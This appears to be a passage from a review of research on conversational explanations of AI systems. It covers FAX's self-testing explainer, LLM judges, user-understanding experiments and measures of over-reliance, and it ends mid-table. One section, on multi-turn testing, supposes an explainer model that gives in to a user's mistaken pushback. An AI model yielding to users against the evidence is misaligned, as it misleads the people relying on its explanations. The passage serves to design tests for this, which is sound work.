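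Asking about altered inputs largely avoids the problem, provided that the alterations are balanced as in Hase and Bansal's test.

### An explainer that tests its own claims

Kim and colleagues moved this kind of test into the explainer itself. Their method, Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), has a language model run explanation tools and answer questions in five steps:

1. It plans what information the question requires.
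2. It runs the tools and receives their outputs as text.
3. It drafts an answer.
4. It splits the draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones on the explained model, with up to three tool calls per claim.
5. It writes the final answer. It keeps claims that passed, drops or rewrites claims that failed, and omits or hedges claims when the test was inconclusive.

The explained models were policies, programs that play Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. A policy chooses each action based on the map, its supplies and its health. The team trained three policies with different rewards. Diamond Seeker looks for diamonds, Item Hoarder collects as much as possible, and Pacifist avoids attacking monsters. The policies can therefore take the same action for different reasons, and someone who only knows the game can't tell which reason applies.

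FAX has four tools. SHAP scores the features of the current state, and HIGHLIGHTS picks out the five most important moments in the game so far. Both can suggest claims, but only the other two tools can test them. State editing changes part of the state, such as the amount of wood, and reruns the policy. The counterfactual tool searches for small changes to the state that alter the policy's action, and accepts one only after running the policy to confirm that the action changes.

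For example, the draft might claim that the policy made a stone pickaxe because it was planning to gather iron. FAX can remove the iron from the state and rerun the policy. The claim fails if the policy still makes the pickaxe and passes if the action changes, although the iron could have mattered for some other reason.

The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a game state and a question. Ten questions are about why the policy did something, eleven about what would happen if something changed, ten about when the policy would take a certain action, and ten about its plans. An evaluator model derives five predictions from each answer to score its faithfulness. Each prediction consists of a claim, a change to the state and the action the policy should then take. Software makes the change and runs the policy, and the score is the share of correct predictions. The evaluator also rates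 how informative and fluent each answer is.

| System | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of raw tool outputs | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model that uses tools freely | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| FAX without the testing step | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection in place of testing | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
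| Full FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

A language model with no information about the policy wrote almost perfectly fluent answers, but 86% of the predictions derived from them were wrong. Access to tools alone hardly helped. FAX is far ahead of the other systems. The differences between those systems are about the same size as the variation between repeated runs, so the dashboard's second place is only weak evidence that it is better than the rest.

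The most convincing part of the study is the comparison with general reflection, in which the model reread the same drafts and decided what to keep, revise or remove without testing anything on the policy. Kim and colleagues rescored both versions in a single evaluation. Full FAX scored 0.22 higher and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios, while reflection was no better than leaving the draft unchanged. The improvement therefore came from running the policy rather than from reconsidering the draft.

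### What the score of 0.46 means

The 46% is the share of predictions that came true when an evaluator model derived them from FAX's answers, not the share of statements in those answers that are true. Some predictions fail because the evaluator misreads an answer or proposes an impossible change. With a smaller evaluator, FAX scored only 28%, though it still came first. The score is useful for comparing systems under the same evaluator, but not as an absolute measure.

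Each answer also has its own test, and an answer that makes a few simple claims may lead to easier predictions than one that describes a whole strategy. Kim and colleagues therefore advise interpreting faithfulness together with informativeness, and they suggest adding a fixed set of test states for all systems.

FAX may have a further advantage because it tests claims with the same tool that the evaluator uses. If FAX answers that the policy attacks once the monster is adjacent, the evaluator can propose making the monster adjacent and correctly predict an attack. On other data, the team gave less credit for predictions that copied a change from the answer, but it doesn't describe doing so for Crafter. The study also includes no version that runs the policy equally often without targeting particular claims, so it is unclear how much the targeting contributes.

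The evaluation involved no people and used language models from only one family, Qwen3. The testing step also raised FAX's token use from 14,900 to about 38,700 per question.

### Why familiar data make a poor test

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on three datasets common in such studies, covering diabetes, loans and whether defendants reoffend. The evaluator predicted whether a change to the input would raise or lower the classifier's probability, so guessing would score about 0.5. The language model without tools scored highest, at 0.74, and FAX scored 0.70.

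A high score for predicting a classifier's behaviour doesn't show that an explanation describes that particular classifier. For example, a language model has read that high blood glucose is associated with diabetes, and any accurate diabetes classifier will have learned the same thing. A general account of diabetes will therefore usually predict the classifier's behaviour, but the language model would give that account just as confidently if the classifier ignored glucose.

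The team tested this by removing the most important feature from each dataset (glucose, the loan amount and the number of previous crimes) and retraining the classifiers. If the language model relied on general knowledge, it would now name features the classifiers couldn't use. FAX stayed at about 0.7, while the score of the model without tools fell. The paper gives that model's new score as 0.60 in the tables and 0.68 in the text, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The fall came mainly from the data on defendants. On diabetes, the score rose slightly, so removing one feature doesn't always expose guessing.

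A cat-photo classifier trained to rely on sofas, like the one suggested earlier for new recordings, would test faithfulness better than an ordinary classifier, because no one could infer its reliance on sofas from general knowledge about cats.

### Language models as judges

Many of these tests use a language model in place of people. The model can split an answer into claims, judge whether the evidence supports them, or take the listener's place in predicting the explained model's output. Chen and colleagues compared language models with people in this last role, using the yes-or-no questions. Agreement was 0.50 between two people, 0.49 between GPT-4 and a person, and 0.34 between an older GPT-3 model and a person. GPT-4 was therefore an acceptable substitute for a person, though people agreed with each other only moderately.

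A judge's ability affects the result. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested how well judges predicted a language model's answers to follow-up questions with and without its explanations. The explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15, because the stronger judge could already predict many answers without them. Human participants also improved with explanations. On one type of follow-up question, the weaker judge scored only 41% without explanations, which is below chance. Judges could decline to answer, so part of the gain may come from their being more willing to guess when given an explanation.

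The kind of follow-up question mattered too. Replacing a key word with a synonym or a broader term often produced the largest gains for the weaker judge. For the stronger judge, changes such as "all" to "some" were among the most effective. The same explanations could therefore look much more or less useful if a developer tested them with only one kind of question. Hong and Roth also warn that judges may simply repeat the model's original answer, and propose counting how often they do so when that answer was wrong.

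Language models that rate faithfulness directly also call texts faithful too often, according to several studies cited in *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025). Their ratings are more accurate if they see the correct answer, use a scale with several levels, and score one fact at a time. Malin and colleagues trained a model on human ratings to combine several automatic scores, and the combined score matched people's ratings better than the separate scores did. They studied question answering and dialogue summaries, not explanations of AI systems.

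FAX's benchmark limits the judge's influence on faithfulness scores, because the judge only makes a prediction, which the benchmark then checks by running the policy. The fluency ratings have no such check, and the same model wrote and rated the answers, which could be one reason for fluency scores of 0.99.

Before relying on a judge, a builder can test it on answers with planted errors. Software can take correct answers about SHAP tables, reverse one sign in half of them, and count how many of the errors the judge catches and how many correct answers it rejects. Chen and colleagues checked their own test similarly, by forcing a model to explain the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test could at least detect very bad explanations.

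### Errors that appear over several turns

All these studies score single answers. Chen and colleagues left dialogue to future work, and FAX answers one question at a time. In a conversation, an explainer model can also contradict itself or accept a false claim from the user.

To find contradictions, the tester can list all the claims in a conversation. Ten answers of three claims each give 435 pairs of claims to compare, so it is easier to start by comparing each claim with the tool output. If two claims about the same score contradict each other, they can't both match the table. Only claims that the tool output can't settle then have to be compared with one another. The tester should also distinguish contradictions from corrections. An explainer model that gets the sign of the income score wrong and later admits the mistake has done better than one that keeps repeating it.

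To test how the explainer model handles false premises, testers need to prepare questions that contain them. The applicant in the loan example might ask, "Since my income counted against me, should I apply with my wife, who earns less?" An answer about joint applications could be accurate in every sentence and still confirm the false belief that the applicant's income counted against the application. A claim checker that checks only the answer's explicit statements would miss this, so it also has to list the answer's unstated assumptions.

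In a fair test, the builder would ask the explainer model each question in two versions, one with a false premise and one with a true premise. The builder would then count how often the model corrects the false premises and how often it wrongly objects to the true ones. If only the corrections were counted, a model that disputes everything would get a perfect score.

The script could then have the user push back. If the applicant replies that the bank's own adviser blamed the income, the SHAP score is still +0.10, and the explainer model should stick to it. In other conversations, the user's objection should be correct, for example that the explainer model has misread the table. A model that gives in both times is following the user rather than the evidence. A test that includes only mistaken users can't detect a model that never gives in.

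## Do people understand an AI system better after the conversation?

An answer can be faithful to the evidence without helping the listener understand the system. The best evidence that conversation helps laypeople comes from the 2023 experiment, because it had 120 participants and human experts wrote the replies. Later experiments that replaced the experts with a language model or a menu of questions had more mixed results.

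### Choosing between three classifiers

In the test before and after the conversation, participants tried to pick the most accurate of three classifiers. Guessing would be right a third of the time on average. For each of the five photos, all three classifiers gave the same label, so participants could base their choice only on the explanations. Zhang and colleagues used classifiers that differ widely in accuracy. On a standard collection of photos, Swin Transformer is right 84.1% of the time, the older VGG-16 71.6%, and the still older AlexNet 56.5%.

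In the Siamese cat example, the right choice was the classifier whose explanation highlighted both the head and the body. A classifier that uses several distinctive features can still recognise a cat when one of them is hidden. Another classifier's explanation also highlighted the background, which is a bad sign because other cats may appear against different backgrounds.

The table gives the average results before and after the chat or the 15 minutes of reading. All rows below the first are self-ratings from 1 to 7.

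| Measure | LIME, expert chat | LIME, reading | Grad-CAM, expert chat | Grad-CAM, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 0.38 → 0.53 | 0.37 → 0.40 | 0.82 → 0.92 | 0.81 → 0.79 |
| Self-rated understanding | 4.03 → 5.30 | 4.57 → 4.60 | 4.17 → 5.43 | 4.07 → 4.40 |
| Usefulness | 5.09 → 5.92 | 5.67 → 5.33 | 5.49 → 6.12 | 5.58 → 5.46 |
| Ease of use | 4.48 → 5.28 | 4.87 → 4.48 | 4.71 → 5.58 | 4.36 → 4.70 |
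| Intention to use explanations | 5.25 → 5.83 | 5.73 → 5.27 | 5.52 → 6.08 | 5.45 → 5.33 |
| Trust in the explanation method | 4.15 → 4.92 | 4.37 → 4.36 | 4.40 → 5.19 | 4.22 → 4.42 |

With both methods, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points more after a chat than after reading, or 0.6 more correct choices out of five. The reported test statistic implies a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the true benefit could be anywhere from one extra correct choice in 20 to one in five.

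Every self-reported measure also rose after the chats, by 0.56 to 1.27 points. People who only reread the material mostly found the explanations less useful than before and were less inclined to use them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these participants grew frustrated trying to make sense of the pictures alone.

### What the choices measure

The team used only photos on which the better classifier had the more sensible explanation. This is reasonable for testing whether people can use an informative explanation, but it means participants can do well on the test without knowing what a classifier is, by following a simple rule such as picking the picture in which the colour covers the animal and nothing else.

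Someone who mistakenly believes that red means warm could choose the correct heatmap because of that belief. The correct one is red over the cat, and this person would expect a cat to be warmer than a sofa. The scores are consistent with this possibility. Before the conversation, participants chose correctly 82% of the time with Grad-CAM, although several people in the same experiment thought the heatmap measured temperature.

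The rule would fail whenever an accurate classifier had an odd-looking heatmap, or a bad one had a heatmap that didn't show it relied on the sofa. The experiment therefore shows that people got better at choosing between classifiers when the explanations were accurate, but it can't show whether they would notice a misleading explanation.

The comparison with reading also doesn't show why the conversations helped. The experts could give participants information that wasn't on the page, perhaps including what a good explanation looks like. A well-written guide might have given them the same information. The study would need a group that reads such a guide to separate the effect of the dialogue from the effect of the extra information.

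### The same test with a language model

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models in place of the experts. They recruited 60 new people at the same university and randomly divided them into three groups of 20. One group talked to EMCEE, the model fine-tuned on generated conversations. Another talked to LLaVA-1.5, the same model without that training. The third reread the material for 15 minutes. They split each group again between four explanation methods, with five people for each combination of group and method.

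Five people each made one choice for each of five photos, or 25 choices in total, so the 0.16 gain in accuracy for EMCEE with LIME means four more correct choices.

| Method (25 choices each) | Reading | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 9 → 8 | 9 → 11 | 9 → 13 |
| Grad-CAM | 20 → 21 | 19 → 21 | 20 → 23 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 → 6 | 6 → 7 | 5 → 11 |
| SHAP | 11 → 12 | 12 → 15 | 12 → 20 |
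| All methods (100 choices) | 45 → 47 | 46 → 54 | 46 → 67 |

Across the four methods, accuracy rose by an average of 0.21 with EMCEE, 0.08 with LLaVA-1.5 and 0.02 with reading. EMCEE produced the largest gain for every method.

Two thirds of EMCEE's gain (14 of 21 extra correct choices) came from Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The comparison with experts' wording left these methods out, so this result, from ten people, is the only evidence that EMCEE can help people with them. Before the conversation, accuracy varied widely among the five who later discussed SHAP with EMCEE (a standard deviation of 0.41 around a mean of 0.48), so one or two of them could account for much of the improvement.

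With Integrated Gradients, all three groups' accuracy started well below the 33% expected from guessing. The maps of single pixels probably led people towards the wrong classifier. After talking to EMCEE, participants still chose wrongly more than half the time.

EMCEE's participants reached final accuracies of 0.52 with LIME and 0.92 with Grad-CAM, almost the same as the human experts' participants in 2023 (0.53 and 0.92). It would be surprising if a model from 2023 explained heatmaps as well as an expert, especially since raters found about one in six of its answers wrong. But with five people per method, one different choice changes the accuracy by four points, so a match this close is partly luck. The test may also be too easy to reveal a difference between EMCEE and the experts, because a few correct hints about what to look for could be enough to do well.

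The self-reported measures, averaged over the four methods, changed as follows.

| Change on a scale from 1 to 7 | Reading | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding | −0.05 | +0.80 | +1.30 |
| Usefulness | −0.14 | +0.29 | +0.73 |
| Ease of use | −0.27 | +0.60 | +1.05 |
| Intention to use explanations | −0.18 | +0.28 | +0.85 |
| Trust in the explanation method | +0.03 | +0.30 | +0.88 |

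### Errors in the reported statistics

Both papers test their results with the F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. Papers report it with two numbers in brackets, called degrees of freedom. In these experiments, the second is the number of participants minus the number of separate cells. It should be 48 for the 2025 study, which had 60 participants in 12 cells, and 116 for the 2023 study, which had 120 participants in four cells.

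Three results in the 2025 paper have the wrong degrees of freedom. The paper reports the tests of whether the groups changed differently in self-rated understanding, intention to use explanations and trust as F(1,116), which would fit the 2023 study. With three groups and 60 people, they should be F(2,48). Both papers also report the same F value for trust, 43.7. Two experiments with different people and a different number of groups are very unlikely to produce the same value, so someone probably copied it from the earlier paper. The 2025 paper also gives the same value, 18.48, for the overall change in correct choices and the overall change in intention.

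The 2023 paper reports an F of 3.92 for two different effects on intention, but gives them different significance levels. With 116 degrees of freedom, 3.92 is the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level, so the printed figures may be the threshold instead of the results.

The most important test in the 2025 paper doesn't have these faults. For correct choices, the difference between the groups' gains is F(2,48) = 5.44 with a p-value of 0.007, and these numbers fit both each other and the sample. They also allow a comparison that the paper doesn't report:

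| Comparison | Difference in gain (percentage points) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| EMCEE and reading | 19 | 7 to 31 |
| EMCEE and LLaVA-1.5 | 13 | 1 to 25 |
| LLaVA-1.5 and reading | 6 | −6 to 18 |

EMCEE therefore helped people more than rereading did. It probably also helped more than the untrained model, but this difference would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for three comparisons. It is unclear whether LLaVA-1.5 helped at all. On the self-reported measures, the averages favour EMCEE with every method, so the direction of the effect is believable, but the three faulty tests shouldn't count as evidence. Checking whether the tables of averages also contain errors would require the raw data.

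### Predicting what the model will do

A stricter test is simulatability, in which people predict the explained model's output. Zhang and colleagues rejected this test for photos because people can recognise a cat without an explanation. It works better for tables of data, where the right answer is less obvious.

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, had online participants predict whether a classifier would put a person's yearly income above or below $50,000. The experiment had three phases:

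1. Participants judged ten people's incomes from intuition alone, before seeing any output from the classifier.
2. They studied ten more cases. For each one, they made a guess, saw the classifier's prediction and its explanations, and then predicted its output for a slightly altered version of the same person.
3. They returned to the original ten people and predicted what the classifier would say about them, without any explanations.

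Half of the participants got a report that showed all the explanations at once. The other half picked questions from a menu, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one attribute changed, and saw the answers in a chat window. Both groups had access to the same information, so the comparison isolates the effect of asking for it.

The team recruited 200 people and analysed data from 107 of them, 54 with the report and 53 with the menu. Both groups had similar intuition at the start (p = 0.39), but the menu group predicted the classifier significantly better at the end (p = 0.004). The reported test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person from the menu group would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the report group about 65% of the time. Self-rated understanding and confidence didn't differ significantly between the groups.

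The analysis left out almost half of the participants, which weakens the result. Some were excluded for relying on "Work Life Balance", an attribute that the team had filled with random values and that the explanations always ranked as least important. This rule removes people who weren't paying attention, but also people who tried to understand and failed. If one interface produced more people who tried and failed, removing them would distort the comparison.

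The menu group also never typed a question, and no language model took part. The experiment is good evidence that choosing what to ask helps more than reading seven kinds of answer at once, but it doesn't show that free conversation helps more than a menu.

Within the menu group, people who asked more about single attributes understood the classifier better (a correlation of 0.51). The best performers typically asked about the most important attributes first, then explored what would happen if one of them changed. An explainer model could suggest this order, but it may be that more capable participants asked better questions.

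### When the alternative is a good written guide

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, made the comparison that the expert study lacked. All 42 participants worked with a model that predicts hourly bike rentals and saw curves showing how each feature, such as temperature, affects its predictions. One group could also put questions to a language model that had access to the prediction model. The other could read answers to common questions, which the team had collected from an earlier trial.

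The team trained the prediction model on too little data, so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. Participants practised on 16 cases with feedback and help. They then made new predictions and answered questions about the model without help.

| Measure | Language model | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about how the model works | 50% | 47% |
| Questions about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% |
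| Average error in participants' own predictions (rentals per hour) | 100.7 | 97.9 |

None of these differences is significant. Both groups predicted rentals better than the model, whose average error was 120.6, and did better than chance on the questions (20% and 17%). Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change the result, but it might. The margin of error on the first row runs from about 9 points in favour of the written answers to 15 in favour of the language model, which includes an effect as large as the one in the expert study. Participants also made little use of the help they had, and the curves may have been clear enough without it.

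In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge loan applications with an AI system's advice. The conversational interface improved their understanding of the system only slightly compared with a dashboard with the same kinds of explanation. A dashboard, like a list of written answers, lets people look up what they want to know, so it is harder to improve on than a page they have already read.

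Other positive results have limitations. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023), 97 people tried to work out why a home robot had lost its internet connection. Those who asked an argument-based system more than one question understood the problem better than people who got a single explanation. But they chose how many questions to ask, so they may have been more motivated from the start. In *SimXAI* (2026), a new conversational component for an existing explanation system helped users answer more questions correctly across 30 sessions. Users found those answers by querying the system, so the result shows that the system was easier to use, not that they learned anything from it.

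### Misreadings that survive an ordinary chat

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) offer one reason why conversation sometimes adds little. They interviewed nine laypeople about a classifier that scores applications for a higher credit limit. The interviewees saw three static explanations one at a time: SHAP scores, the smallest changes that would reach a target score, and ICE curves, which show how one applicant's score would change if a single feature varied.

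People generally read correctly what an explanation showed. When they wanted to know something it didn't show, they rarely noticed that it was missing. Instead, they guessed how the explanation worked. Four of the nine people thought that a feature with a negative SHAP score had to be increased. A negative score only means that the current value lowered the prediction, which doesn't establish what a higher value would do. Seven assumed that the features in the list of smallest changes were the most important. All nine judged importance from the ICE curves, for example by their steepness.

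The interviewees then saw all three explanations side by side. Together these contained every answer, but many interviewees kept relying on their favourite and treated the others as confirmation. Next, they used a chatbot that, like most current systems, matched each question with a suitable explanation. It gave them the right information but never told them that their earlier interpretation was wrong, so they often kept believing it.

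The team's own chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and presents one that can. This design follows research on teaching, which found that people give up a misconception more readily when a text names it, explains the error and supplies an alternative.

In an online experiment with 316 people, one group saw only the static explanation with a short note, another used a version of the chatbot that explained limits but gave no alternative, and a third used the full version. Then, without the chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. For six of the questions, the right answer was that the question couldn't be answered from the explanation.

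| Help before the test | SHAP, all questions | SHAP, answerable | SHAP, unanswerable | ICE, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static explanation only | 49.3% | 67.6% | 37% | 40.1% |
| Chatbot that explains limits | 61.5% | 79.2% | 50% | 49.2% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 76.0% | 80.4% | 73% | 72.0% |

The figures for unanswerable questions can be calculated from the two columns before them. These questions account for most of the improvement, and people may have done better on them by getting into the habit of answering "cannot tell". The chatbot had just shown them many cases in which this was true, and someone who gave that answer every time would score 60% overall. But that habit would have lowered the scores on answerable questions, and those rose too.

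The group without a chatbot also spent about ten minutes on the study, while users of the full version spent 16 and had to ask at least ten questions. The online experiment had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so the evidence that ordinary chat isn't enough comes from nine interviews. Xuan and colleagues also tested whether people understood the explanation rather than the classifier. Understanding the explanation may be more urgent for laypeople, because an applicant who misreads a SHAP chart could change the wrong thing.

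### Why feeling and knowing come apart

Objective understanding is how well people do in a test, and subjective understanding is how well they think they understand. In the 2023 study, these differed even before the conversations. People who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps chose correctly more than twice as often as people who saw LIME images, yet both groups rated their understanding at about 4 out of 7. One explanation, given by Zhang and colleagues, is that people can easily pick the sensible heatmap and still be puzzled about where the colours come from.

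People also overestimate how well they know how something works, and often don't realize it until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. He and colleagues suspect that explanation interfaces create this illusion, and that fluent answers from a language model strengthen it by making explanations sound more plausible. The interviews about credit limits show how it can arise, because people who fill a gap with a guess without noticing have no reason to feel unsure.

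LLaVA-1.5's results in the 2025 study fit this pattern. Its users rated their understanding 0.80 points higher after the chat, more than half of EMCEE's gain, but their choices improved too little to distinguish them from people who had only reread the page. Some of the higher rating may reflect politeness, or enjoyment of a system that answered every question, though raters judged more than a quarter of its answers incorrect.

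People can also understand more without feeling that they do. Mindlin and colleagues' menu group learned more than the report group but didn't feel that it had. A conversation can teach people how much they don't know, which could keep their ratings of their own understanding low even as they learn. For example, someone who thought a heatmap was a thermal image may have been confident before the chat and no more confident after learning what it actually shows.

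Participants were also poor at judging which answers had helped them. In the menu group, the best performers made the most use of answers about changing one attribute, but both the best and worst performers rated these answers the least useful. Dropping the lowest-rated type of answer would therefore have removed the one most closely associated with understanding. Ratings are still worth collecting, because people who find explanations tiresome will stop reading them.

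### Does the understanding last?

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested people days or weeks after a conversation about an AI system. All the studies described here tested participants in the same session. Kruschel and colleagues, Mindlin and colleagues, and Xuan and colleagues at least removed the help before the final test, so participants had to rely on what they remembered from minutes earlier.

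In a trial run with 80 computer science students, Mindlin and colleagues used medical data, and the students struggled to remember numerical thresholds long enough to apply them to the next patient. The team switched to the income data, in which most attributes are categories, such as occupation. A layperson learning about a medical classifier won't be able to switch to easier data.

A delayed test should separate remembering an explanation from understanding it. *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025) describes a way to do this. Participants named aloud the features they remembered as relevant to an AI system's decision, and separately indicated whether each feature raised or lowered the estimated risk. A loan applicant who remembers that income mattered, but not whether it raised or lowered the estimated risk, would be no better prepared for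 the next application.

For a study of heatmaps, the builder could invite participants back after two weeks and give them new photos, including some with misleading explanations. Corrected misconceptions would deserve particular attention, because the research on teaching that Xuan and colleagues cite suggests that new information doesn't simply erase an old belief. A participant who accepts during the chat that no camera measured heat could still see a red patch two weeks later and think of warmth.

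## Do conversational explanations lead people to trust AI too much?

In both the 2023 and 2025 heatmap studies, participants trusted the explanation method more after a conversation. The studies can't show whether that trust was justified, because all the photos had sensible explanations. A conversation about a heatmap that failed to show the classifier's reliance on a sofa might have raised the ratings just as much.

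In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people explanation charts from seven scenarios, with and without accompanying text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. The text raised ratings of understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, and people with the least experience of such charts gained most. Like the earlier work, the study didn't test whether participants would follow the AI system when it was wrong.

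### Measuring reliance

Appropriate reliance means following an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Counting how often people agree with the system doesn't distinguish between these cases. Agreement also doesn't always show reliance, because, as *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out, someone who agrees with the advice may have reached the same decision alone.

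Researchers therefore often ask participants to decide twice, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice and any explanation. The table shows ten invented decisions about loan applications.

| Application | First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | No disagreement |
| 2 | Right | Right | Right | No disagreement |
| 3 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No disagreement |
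| 4 | Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| 5 | Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| 6 | Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| 7 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| 8 | Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| 9 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| 10 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the usual measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the advice, here 8/10. The switch fraction covers only the seven applications where the participant first disagreed with the AI, and is 5/7 because the participant switched five times. Two further measures take account of whether the advice was right:

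$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{first decision wrong, advice right}} = \frac{3}{4}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right decisions kept}}{\text{first decision right, advice wrong}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A low relative AI reliance (RAIR) indicates under-reliance, and a low relative self-reliance (RSR) indicates over-reliance. The advice raised this participant's correct decisions from five to six, but accuracy alone would not show that the participant also abandoned two correct decisions to follow wrong advice.

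When the answer is a number, researchers can measure reliance with the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people move towards the AI's estimate. If someone changes their estimate from 100 to 150 after the AI suggests 200, they have moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that little research has examined how valid the different measures are across fields, and that their names vary.

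### The loan experiment

He and colleagues used this two-decision design with 306 people recruited online. Each person judged ten loan applicants based on 11 features, such as income and credit history. The researchers chose the applicants so that the AI system was right on seven and wrong on three. In a pilot without AI advice, people got about 60% right.

Everyone saw the system's advice before the final decision, but the help that came with it differed:

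- One group got the advice alone.
- A dashboard offered five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction.
- A menu chatbot offered the same explanations in response to questions that users picked from a list.
- A second menu chatbot also compared the explanations with the three features that the participant had named as reasons for the first decision.
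- A chatbot based on GPT-4 let participants type any question, ran the explanation tools and put their output into words.

| Measure | Advice alone | Dashboard | Menu chatbot | Menu chatbot with comparison | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions matching the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
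| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Right advice accepted | 76% | 86% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 70% | 85% | 87% | 85% | 93% |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The paper doesn't report how often people accepted right and wrong advice, but this can be calculated from the first two rows. In the language model group, participants followed the advice on 8.9 of ten applications and got 6.3 right. If they accepted $x$ pieces of right advice and $y$ pieces of wrong advice, then $x + y = 8.9$ and $x + (3 - y) = 6.3$, so $x = 6.1$ and $y = 2.8$. Without explanations, the same calculation gives 5.3 and 2.1. Participants with the language model accepted 0.8 more pieces of right advice and 0.7 more of wrong advice, so their accuracy hardly changed.

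All four kinds of explanation lowered RSR significantly compared with advice alone, and the language model lowered it significantly more than the dashboard did. The difference between the language model and the menu chatbots wasn't significant. The first menu chatbot was the only interface that significantly raised RAIR, so it reduced under-reliance. No interface significantly improved accuracy.

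Anyone who followed every recommendation would have decided correctly 70% of the time, more often than any group did. So people who can't tell good advice from bad are right to follow a system that is more accurate than they are. The explanations failed because they didn't help people tell the difference.

The abstract claims that conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but neither difference was significant. Compared with advice alone, the dashboard and both menu chatbots made the system seem easier to understand and predict. *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023), a Delft master's thesis on the same experiment before the team added the language model, reports average ratings on a five-point scale of 3.18 with advice alone, 3.67 with the dashboard, and 3.78 and 3.79 with the menu chatbots. The language model group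 accepted the most wrong advice, but its trust ratings were slightly lower than those of the other groups with explanations, so trust ratings can be a poor guide to over-reliance.

The language model result is less certain than the others. He and colleagues added this group later, outside their preregistered plan, so they did not randomly assign people between it and the other groups. Its participants also spent an hour on a task expected to take 30 minutes, and tired people may accept what they are told. RSR is calculated from at most three decisions per person, because the system was wrong only three times.

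RSR can also miss over-reliance because it leaves out cases where the user's first decision is wrong. Aishwarya found that users of the menu chatbots agreed with the system more often than the group without explanations, even before they saw its advice. They had apparently learned how the system decides from earlier applications. Users who learn its mistakes this way start with a wrong decision, so RSR doesn't count those cases.

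### Does an illusion of understanding explain it?

He and colleagues suspect that the illusion of explanatory depth caused the over-reliance. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in which people became much less confident that they understood bicycles or zips when they had to explain them in detail. It also cites a study by Chromik and colleagues in which users felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations, but predicted its decisions poorly.

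The loan data partly fit this account, but they can't show that an illusion of understanding caused over-reliance. People who thought the explanations had improved their grasp of the important features tended to have a lower RSR (a correlation of −0.29), and so did people who scored higher on the study's objective measure of understanding (−0.30).

The objective measure is also questionable. It compares the three features that participants gave as reasons for their own decision with the system's SHAP ranking. Someone who copied the ranking would score well, even though someone who understood it but disagreed would score badly. The language model group scored significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations. Its members may have understood less, or they may have kept their own reasons while adopting the system's decision.

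In a direct test modeled on the original experiments, participants would rate their understanding after the conversation, explain in their own words how the system reaches its decisions, and then rate their understanding again. A large drop in the ratings would reveal an illusion of understanding. Comparing the drop after a fluent conversation with the drop after a dashboard would show whether fluency makes the illusion worse.

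### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Other experiments have people judge a language model's own answers. They show how people respond when a model gives fluent reasons for a wrong answer, though the model isn't explaining a separate AI system.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports the largest experiment with detailed figures. The researchers gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and some of its answers included an explanation, links to sources, or both.

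| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Wanted to ask a follow-up (right / wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% / 65.3% |
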